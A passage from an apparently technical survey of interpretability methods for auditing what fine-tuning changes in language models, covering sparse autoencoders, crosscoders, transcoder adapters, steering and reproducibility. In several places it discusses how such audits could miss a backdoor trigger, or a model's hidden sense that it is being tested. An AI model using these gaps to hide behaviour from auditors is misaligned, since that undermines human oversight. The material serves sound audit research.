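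The test also patches only one layer, while fine-tuning changes later layers too. Minder and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.482 between the complete base and chat models over whole replies. Running the base activations through the chat model's later layers, with no latents added, reduced this to 0.282. Changes in the later layers therefore account for about 40% of the original divergence, and a dictionary trained on layer 13 cannot explain that share.

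Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's. The model began to follow instructions once half the layers were replaced. But when asked who trained it, it named OpenAI in the early stages, and it correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement reached layers 20–25. A dictionary for layer 13 could therefore capture a difference in how the model treats instructions and still miss much of what determines how it identifies itself.

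Using the chat model's later layers also affects what the score means, because those layers have learned to respond to the chat model's activations. A direction may change the output strongly there and do little in the base model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the opposite arrangement, putting a fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, which was 36.3% accurate on the task. Replacing the base model's activations at layer 18 along only a few of the directions that differed most between the two models raised its accuracy to 73.0%. With 16 directions, the patched model had 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, although part of that is accuracy the base model already had. On this narrow task, the base model's later layers could use most of what fine-tuning had added, and the patch didn't need a sparse dictionary.

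### Replacing the change at every layer

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid several of these limits by modelling the change in computation instead of the change in activations. Each layer of a language model contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Their method keeps the fine-tuned model's attention but puts back the base model's MLPs. Beside each one, it adds a small sparse network called a transcoder adapter, which learns what fine-tuning added to that MLP's output:

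new MLP output = base MLP output + adapter output

Whether each adapter is active depends only on the combined model's own activations, so the combined model can write replies without the original fine-tuned model running alongside it. Writing replies this way is a much harder test than predicting one token at a time from activations that already contain the answer.

The researchers trained adapters for two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, they measured how often the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

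| Model compared with the reasoning model | Top token differs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapters (L0 of 0.1) | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapters (L0 of 10) | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs retrained directly | 8.5% |

The densest adapters performed nearly as well as MLPs retrained without sparsity. The combined models stayed coherent over thousands of tokens and wrote replies about as long as the reasoning models'. For the larger pair, with 32 billion parameters, the combined model nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy on standard benchmarks. The adapters produced most of the reasoning behaviour, since restoring the base MLPs without them removed most of it.

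Part of this success comes from the training objective. The adapters' loss includes errors in the activations and the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model's predictions, so they are trained directly to match its output. A diff-SAE is trained only to reconstruct differences, and its loss doesn't account for which ones affect the next token. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from covering every layer and how much from training on the output.

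With the adapters, researchers can test a behaviour by removing latents and letting the model write a complete answer. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 adapter latents, or 2.5% of the total. Removing them shortened replies by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the original reasoning model also shortened its replies, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

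A language model classed only 9% of the adapter latents as reasoning behaviour, compared with about 48% as general language and 37% as technical subjects such as mathematics and code. Every latent describes some change in an MLP's output, but Hu and colleagues point out that the change may be superficial, such as the same information written in a slightly rotated direction. The adapters also take the fine-tuned model's attention as given, so they can't show how fine-tuning changed it.

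## Why can latents that reconstruct activations well miss what drives behaviour?

A dictionary learns to reconstruct the parts of an activation that vary most, which may not be the parts that the model's later layers use to produce its output. It can therefore explain 99% of the variance in a model's activations and capture almost nothing of what determines the output. The risk is greatest when comparing two models, because the change made by fine-tuning often accounts for only a small share of the variance.

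### Two measures of the same error

Let δ be an SAE's reconstruction error on some token. The training loss is ‖δ‖², the squared length of the error, whichever way δ points. The effect on the model's predictions does depend on the direction. For a small error, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it is about

½ δᵀJᵀFJδ

Here J is the Jacobian, which lists how much each logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. Jδ is therefore the list of logit changes that the error causes. F is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, which accounts for how much those changes alter the probabilities. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes F as a covariance matrix computed from the model's own next-token probabilities. The whole expression is therefore half the variance of the logit changes, with each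 token weighted by its probability.

Suppose a model gives two tokens 50% each, and an error raises one logit by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. The variance of the logit changes is 0.04 and the divergence is about 0.02. If the error raises both logits by 0.2, the variance is zero and the predictions stay the same. If the model instead gives one token 99%, raising that token's logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a divergence of only about 0.0008. All three errors could have the same length in activation space, and therefore the same training loss.

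Errors of the same size can affect the output very differently depending on their direction, because they pass through many layers. In *FishBack* (2026), the sensitivity matrix JᵀFJ at one layer is the next layer's matrix multiplied on both sides by the Jacobian of the step between them, so even mild distortions compound. If each of 20 layers stretches one direction by 10% and shrinks another by 10%, an error along the stretched direction ends up about 55 times as long as an error along the other that started at the same length. If the output is equally sensitive to both directions at the end, the longer error produces about 3,000 times as much KL divergence.

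Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to the activations of real models and measured the change in loss. The length of the vector was only weakly correlated with this change, and the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in the activation, predicted the effect much better, especially in later layers and for shorter vectors.

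### When 99% of the variance is 1% of the output

Suppose an activation varies along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the model's output is

output = 0.01 × (value along the large direction) + 1 × (value along the small direction)

Variance scales with the square of the weight, so the large direction contributes 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the output's variance, and the small direction contributes 1.

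| | Variance of activation | Share of activation variance | Contribution to output variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large direction | 100 | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Small direction | 1 | 1% | 1 | 99% |

A dictionary with only one latent will learn the large direction, which explains 99% of the variance in the activations but only about 1% of the variation in the output. A dictionary that learned the small direction instead would capture 99% of the output's variation, but a researcher who looked only at reconstruction quality would think it had failed.

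With room for two latents, the dictionary could learn both directions and the problem would disappear. But real dictionaries may use extra latents for finer versions of what they already cover. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 small had separate latents for the word "by" in contexts such as "led by", "killed by" and "directed by". An SAE trained to reproduce the model's output had latents for "by" that covered a broad range of contexts.

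They also found a real case that resembles the two-direction example. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the direction with the most variance mainly separates the first token of a text, and to a lesser extent end-of-text markers, from everything else. At all later positions, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from another text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 directions by variance. Yet the ordinary SAE reconstructed this direction faithfully. It also had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, in a region where the output-trained SAE had only two.

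*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that directions chosen for their average effect on later layers may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. So we can't tell from a high percentage of variance explained whether a dictionary has captured what drives behaviour.

### Four ways to miss a cause

Several different problems can separate a dictionary's latents from the causes of a behaviour, and they need different tests.

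| Problem | Simple case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is in the reconstruction error | The dictionary rebuilds (10, 1) as (10, 0), but the output depends on the second number | Add the error back and see whether the output recovers |
| Later layers don't read an active latent | A latent rebuilds the 10 exactly, but the output ignores the first number | Remove the latent and see whether the output changes |
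| A latent only correlates with the cause | Two latents are active on the same texts, but the output depends on one of them | Remove each latent separately |
| Fine-tuning changed only the later layers | The activation is (3, 4) in both models, but the base model outputs the first number and the fine-tuned model the second | Run the same activation through both models' later layers |

No dictionary trained on this layer can solve the last problem, however well it reconstructs activations, because the two models' activations are identical there. A diff-SAE would be trained on differences of zero, and a crosscoder's training would not favour latents exclusive to one model. Patching the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model at this layer would also change nothing, so the KL gap would be zero even though the models behave differently. In Gemma 2 2B, changes after layer 13 accounted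 for about 40% of the divergence between the base and chat models. Researchers can reduce this problem by covering more layers or by modelling what each layer computes, as transcoder adapters do.

### Does the reconstruction error contain causes?

Early evidence suggested that leaving out an SAE's reconstruction error affects the model's behaviour. In 2024, Gurnee called these errors pathological because replacing activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than replacing them with random vectors at the same distance from the originals.

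*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced Gurnee's result but concluded that the comparison was misleading. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and perturbed the model along the difference between two of them. Against this baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. At layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as the baseline perturbations, although the match varied between layers.

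So an SAE's errors are about as damaging as an ordinary displacement of the same length. This is roughly what one would expect, because the loss ignores direction and so penalises harmful and harmless errors of the same length equally.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, which they call "dark matter". They took about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models and fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Random noise would not be predictable in this way, so SAEs seem to miss whole groups of directions consistently. Shrinkage was not the main reason the error was predictable, because it would make the predicted error point the same way as the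 activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

The rest of the error, which the linear map can't predict, may be harder to remove. At the middle layers Engels and colleagues studied, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed. When they trained a separate SAE on each part of one dictionary's error, the SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents. They suggest that this part contains fewer concepts that still lack a latent, in which case a larger dictionary will not capture it.

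Both parts of the error affect the model, since adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. A behaviour that an auditor is looking for could therefore depend on the error, although an average over ordinary text can't show whether any particular behaviour does.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In its experiments, a model predicted text better from an SAE's reconstructions than from its own activations. The researchers split the reconstruction error into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction, and found that most of it was perpendicular. Adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33, but adding the parallel part back lowered it by 0.11, so the SAE had discarded some useful information along with the noise.

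However, a reconstruction that predicts text better than the model's own activations has still changed the model's behaviour, which is what an auditor wants to understand. If the gradient were a good guide to changes of this size, the perpendicular part of the error should also have had almost no effect. Its effect was three times that of the parallel part, so the errors were too large for the small-error formula to hold.

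Some methods for tracing causes don't test the role of the SAE's reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows a common procedure for finding circuits, the sets of components responsible for a task. It computes the error on the original prompt and holds it fixed while changing the latents. This preserves the model's normal output by construction, but the experiment can't show how much of the behaviour passes through the error. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work by Marks and others in which a significant share of some latents' effects passed through later reconstruction errors.

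### Activity, correlation and effect

Even if a dictionary captures the right directions, a researcher still has to find them among thousands of latents, usually by scoring each latent on how closely its activity tracks the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether such scores predict the effect of intervening on a latent.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the highest-scoring latent hardly changed this probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though this altered the activation only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but it shows how a latent can be active and relevant to the topic yet nearly irrelevant to the answer.

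They also prove that no score based only on activations and outputs can solve this in general. A small example conveys the idea. Suppose the second number of an activation is 0 on every prompt a researcher has collected. Two possible models, with outputs

y = x₁  and  y = x₁ + 5x₂

then give identical results on every prompt. Adding 1 to the second number changes the output by 0 in one model and by 5 in the other. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the data never vary in the direction of the intervention.

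For a language model, the researcher can compute the missing information from the gradient, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did to find latents behind misaligned answers. To estimate the effect of an intervention, the researcher multiplies the change it makes to the activation by the gradient of the output, then averages the result over prompts.

Guo and colleagues tested the gradient estimate on 11 tasks with four pairs of models and SAEs. In 91–97% of cases where removing a single latent had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall. A linear probe, which predicts the output from a latent's activity across prompts, was right in 17–35% of these cases. That is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the probe used only the last token. If a latent was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which always counted as wrong. Sets of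 latents chosen by the gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by the probe.

Other recent results also show that a latent's activity is a poor guide to its effect. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing an SAE's most active latents from a small puzzle-solving model did no more damage than removing the same number at random. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 1B. Their reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of error in predicting how latents act in combination. Within this small group, SAEs that reconstructed activations better were therefore not a safer choice for predicting the effects of interventions.

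Gradients can also miss causes of behaviour, because they describe only the effects of small changes. In the earlier example, three latents together push a total to 4.5, and the model misbehaves whenever the total is above 2. Slightly reducing any one latent doesn't change the behaviour, so the gradient for each is zero, even though together they cause the misbehaviour. Finding this cause requires removing several latents at once.

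### What successful steering shows

Steering is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than correlation, but researchers sometimes read too much into the results. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it misbehave, the later layers can turn that direction into misbehaviour, but the model may never do this without steering.

Suppose the later layers read a direction with a weight of 1, and real activations range from −0.1 to 0.1 along it. Steering by 5 changes the output by 5, but in normal operation the direction changes it by at most 0.1. The steering experiment would look impressive even though the direction explains almost none of the model's normal behaviour.

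Two earlier results show that steering can produce behaviour that the unsteered model doesn't have. Adding the toxic persona latent made most of GPT-4o's answers misaligned, and adding the direction for the false baking claim made a model endorse the claim before fine-tuning had taught it. In both cases the later layers could respond to the added direction, but there was no sign that the unsteered model used it this way. These results are evidence of what fine-tuning could use, but they aren't enough to show what it did use.

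To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to test values that the direction takes on real text. These values should differ depending on whether the behaviour occurs, and swapping them should change the behaviour. In their layer 10 experiment, Braun and colleagues replaced the component's value with one from another text. This kept the component within its normal range, so they could conclude that its exact value mostly doesn't matter. Steering at several times a latent's highest observed activation, as some experiments on chat models did, can't support that kind of conclusion.

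Steering experiments also need a fair control, for the same reason that reconstruction errors did. Lee and Heimersheim found that every type of SAE latent they tested affected GPT-2 small more than a completely random direction did. But some latents had more effect than the difference between two realistic activations and others had less, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't by itself show that a latent is special.

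The effect should also be specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) removes a latent from a toy model and divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that removing the latent causes general damage instead of mainly affecting the intended output. A negative result can also mislead. In one of the same project's checks, the latent pointed the opposite way from the concept, so steering with it pushed the output below zero. The model's final ReLU set that output to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 until the researchers corrected the sign.

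Even a good score on a causal test doesn't guarantee that training found the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some parts left random matched fully trained ones on a test of how cleanly latents can edit facts.

### Training dictionaries on the output

The obvious remedy is to train the dictionary on its effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 with end-to-end SAEs. They replaced an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence between the original and resulting predictions, along with the usual sparsity term.

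At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the end-to-end SAEs increased the loss less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE with the same L0. An ordinary SAE with about 69 active latents per token did about as well as an end-to-end SAE with 28. By this measure, more than half of the ordinary SAE's activity was unnecessary for predicting text.

But the model may have reached the same output through a different computation, as its activations in later layers were much further from the original ones than with an ordinary SAE. At layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions averaged only 31% of the original activations' length, except at the first position. The model can partly compensate because it rescales activations before using them. The latents also varied a good deal between training runs. To discourage different computations, Braun and colleagues trained another version that also penalizes reconstruction errors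 in all the later layers. It needed about 37 active latents for a similar loss, and the activations in later layers were about as close to the original ones as with an ordinary SAE.

Lee and Heimersheim found that, among SAEs with a similar L0, steering with the latents of the pure end-to-end SAE affected GPT-2 small the least, even though latents trained on the output might be expected to have stronger effects. They suspect that these latents point in more evenly spread directions, many of which the model hardly responds to. They also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair.

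Olmo and colleagues found a way to use gradients without changing the loss. Their gradient SAE still learns to reconstruct activations, but it chooses the active latents differently. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the latents with the largest values zᵢ. The gradient SAE keeps those with the largest

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · g|

where g is the gradient of the model's loss and β sets how much it counts. The decoder then has to rebuild the activation mostly from directions that affect the output. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions only slightly. Steering improved much more: adding a latent raised the probability of its associated words by over five times as much, on average, as in a TopK SAE. Most of the gain came from having fewer latents that did nothing.

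Later work suggests that ordinary SAEs miss less of what drives behaviour than the end-to-end results imply. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the loss increase and usually worked as well as using the KL term throughout. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE gave more than half of the benefit. A change that small can't add thousands of missing concepts, so much of the improvement probably comes from correcting an error that many reconstructions share. The effect on interpretability was mixed. For ReLU SAEs, the latents matched known concepts better and allowed cleaner edits to facts, but were worse for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

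In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow removed activation directions that had little effect on the model's final layer, then trained an SAE on what remained. To choose the directions, they averaged the Jacobian of Gemma 2 2B over 1,000 short prompts and kept the 1,536 of 2,304 directions with the strongest average effect. Concepts were at least as easy to detect with simple classifiers in the remaining activations as before, but the gains mostly disappeared after SAE training. Even without an SAE, removing the other third of the directions raised the model's loss by 5–8% of the increase caused by setting the whole activation to zero.

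An average Jacobian is also poor at identifying directions that drive rare behaviour. If a direction matters only when a backdoor's trigger is present, and none of the 1,000 prompts contains that trigger, the direction's average effect will look small. Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that a direction with little average effect may matter in specific contexts.

### The case for reconstruction

Training on reconstruction doesn't require anyone to choose a behaviour, an answer or a measure of harm in advance, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Noroozi and colleagues cite Peng and others (2026), who argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts, even if other methods are better at steering or tracing circuits.

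End-to-end training doesn't need a chosen behaviour either, because it uses all of the model's next-token predictions, but it depends on what affects those predictions in the training text. Suppose a model represents whether it is being tested, and this changes its behaviour only when it has access to a company's files. On ordinary web pages the representation has no effect on the next word, so training doesn't reward an end-to-end SAE for keeping it. An ordinary SAE has an advantage here because its training ignores the output, so it might keep the representation if the representation varies enough.

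An ordinary SAE favours latents that explain the most variance in the activations, so it tends to miss a concept that is weak and rare. A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between two models' activations, so features the models share don't compete for its latents. But it still favours the largest changes, which may be changes in style.

Output-based training also takes more time and computation. Braun and colleagues' SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary ones, and the gap can be much wider in practice. In Karvonen's example of training six SAEs on a model's middle layer, producing the activations can take up to 48 times as much computation. Ordinary training can stop the model halfway through and use the stored activations for all six SAEs, while end-to-end training has to run the whole model, including a backward pass, separately for each one.

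Estimating effects after training takes far less compute, because the gradient method needs only one backward pass per prompt to cover all the latents. A researcher can therefore train a dictionary on reconstruction, use gradients to shortlist latents, and then test the shortlisted latents by removing them. The researcher still has to choose an output to measure, but can use the learned latents to help choose it. This approach can't recover a cause that the dictionary left in its reconstruction error, so the test has to include that error too.

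## How much of a dictionary comes from the model, and how much from its own training?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights may share fewer than half of their latents. The latents that recur account for most of the reconstruction, so dictionaries aren't entirely arbitrary, but any particular latent may be missing from another run. Differences between separately trained dictionaries of two models are therefore weak evidence that the models differ. This is a good reason to train one dictionary on both models, or to start from a single dictionary, although neither removes the dependence on training.

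### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed, a number that sets an SAE's random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

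The two Pythia SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. If one of the Pythia SAEs had come from a base model and the other from its fine-tuned version, 58% of the latents would have looked new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its closest match in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that a person could easily name.

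The overlap was smaller for dictionaries with more latents or more active latents per token, and larger after longer training. The latents that were active least often were the least likely to recur. This is bad for auditing, because a behaviour added by fine-tuning may be rare in ordinary text.

Starting weights can also create agreement. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so matches between those SAEs may partly reflect their common start. Similarly, Minder and colleagues started each crosscoder latent with the same weights for both models, so every latent began as perfectly shared. This is a sensible choice because a latent then becomes exclusive to one model only if training makes it so, but a latent that training barely changed would also count as shared.

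### What recurs

The most detailed reply to these results comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent's decoder vector had a close match in the other runs. On average, a latent had a match in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. This overlap is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the model was different, the dictionaries were smaller, and the test compared only decoder vectors.

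Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents from the reconstructions, taking out four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both reconstruction and next-word prediction. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. However, an average over ordinary text can hide the importance of a latent that matters only for a rare backdoor.

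Although individual unstable latents rarely recurred, as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along

(2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3)

Both sets span the same space, but no vector in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no matching latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known concepts lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while the latents for these 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. Where it does, reporting a group of related latents in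 a diff is more reliable than reporting any one of them.

The sparsity rule made a large difference:

| Sparsity rule | Average L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusive latents in crosscoders, but it is among the least reproducible rules for SAEs. More training didn't solve the problem, since about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling latents from several runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the pooled latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. The same approach might work for crosscoders, but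 they didn't test it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs. They propose using the average similarity across two dictionaries, and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is compatible with the less favourable results above, because the average would be 0.80 if 70% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of only 0.33.

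### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they found:

| Training tokens | Latents with the same partner by encoder and decoder | Latents that also have similarities above 0.7 |
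|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

On one standard test of reconstruction, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens did only slightly worse than the reference, and the one trained on 25 million came very close to it. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off could therefore end up with a dictionary that had almost none of the reference's latents. Kumar's backdoor crosscoder was trained on a twentieth of the smallest number of tokens tested here.

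The middle column probably overstates the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents had the same index in both SAEs, which is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. The latents in one of these pairs had almost no similarity. The one in the small-data SAE responded to the word "average", while the one in the reference SAE responded to mathematical formatting.

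The choice of training data also affects the dictionary. Training on activations that were far apart, instead of ones chosen at random, usually made the latents easier to describe but the reconstructions worse. Researchers who train separate dictionaries on two models should at least use the same text for both.

### Absorption

A latent that recurs in every run can still be misleading. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that latents for general concepts are often inactive on some of the examples they seem to cover, because a more specific latent represents the general concept's direction instead.

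Suppose a model represents the feature "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the feature "is the word 'short'" as (0, 1). The word "short" has both features, so its activation is (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct this activation with one latent per feature, each at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ and an L0 of 2. It can reconstruct it equally well with the "short" latent alone, if that latent has the decoder vector (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty to 1.41λ and the L0 to 1, so training favours a "starts with S" latent that stays inactive on "short".

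Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the latent but kept its "starts with S" component, the effect disappeared. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

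The same arithmetic suggests that absorption could hide differences in a crosscoder. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new concept, (0, 1), that appears only together with an old one, (1, 0). The base activation is then (1, 0) and the fine-tuned activation is (1, 1). A crosscoder could represent the concepts separately, using a shared latent for the old one and an exclusive latent for the new one, with an L1 penalty of 3λ. But one latent with the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstructs both activations with a penalty of only 2.41λ. Its relative decoder norm is 0.65 by Minder and colleagues' formula, far below their cutoff of 0.9, so a search for exclusive latents would miss the new concept. Chanin and colleagues tested only SAEs on single models, so how often this happens is unknown.

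### Random models and random dictionaries

A latent can be easy to describe without representing something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on the randomized models and had a language model write and grade descriptions of a sample of latents.

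In the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. One likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are rare. Even a random network gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents for individual words even if the network has learned nothing.

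Two other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that the number of different tokens activating each latent increased in later layers of trained models, while in random models most latents responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2 and found that few latents recurred across seeds, even though the latents' descriptions could still score highly.

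*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used real models and made parts of the dictionary random instead. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. The variance explained column is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other two columns are for BatchTopK SAEs.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Identifying a concept from one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
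| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | – | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 58% | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 60% | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that good scores on standard metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. The clearest evidence is that a random decoder did as well as a trained one at identifying a concept from one latent. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

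The evidence from fact editing is weaker, because the only version that matched full training was not very random. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given concept's direction. Training within the 0.8 limit can raise this to about 0.6, so the vectors could still learn a lot. The dictionaries with fully random parts were clearly worse at editing and reconstruction, so training did help.

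The paper's test on artificial data is more worrying for model diffing. The data had 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others, and each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK and two other designs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. The paper didn't test crosscoders, but the result fits their tendency to overlook rare differences.

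### Decoder norms don't show what activates a latent

A crosscoder can cover several layers of one model. If a latent's decoder vectors have similar lengths at every layer, the latent appears to represent something that involves all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders*, a paper listed at ICML 2026, using crosscoders that cover eight layers. They first divided the sum of each latent's decoder vector lengths by the largest length. The result is 8 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if only one layer has a nonzero vector. For Pythia-410M, the average was above 7.

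They then set one layer's activation to zero at the encoder's input and measured how much the latent's value changed. They repeated this for every layer and divided the sum of the changes by the largest change. The average was about 2. A latent would score about 2 if, for example, removing one layer changed its value by 80% and removing any one of the other seven changed it by 11%. So on average, only one or two layers effectively determine whether a latent is active.

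The concept may also exist in other layers. Decoder lengths show where a latent helps to reconstruct activations, while the second test shows where the encoder gets its information. If a concept persists through all eight layers, detecting it in one may be enough to reconstruct it in the rest.

Demou and colleagues redesigned the crosscoder by linking the layers' weights and randomly hiding some layers from the encoder during training. This roughly doubled the second score. In the Gemma 2 2B experiments, a language model classified 3,319 of the new crosscoder's latents as representing a meaning instead of a surface pattern, compared with 405 for a standard crosscoder. These results come from one training run per design.

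They didn't test crosscoders on two models, but the relative decoder norm has the same limitation because it describes only the decoder. To find out which model's activations make a latent active, a researcher could replace one model's activation at the encoder's input with its average and measure how much the latent changes. A latent with a relative decoder norm of 0.5 might depend almost entirely on the fine-tuned model's activations.

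### Change without a new mechanism

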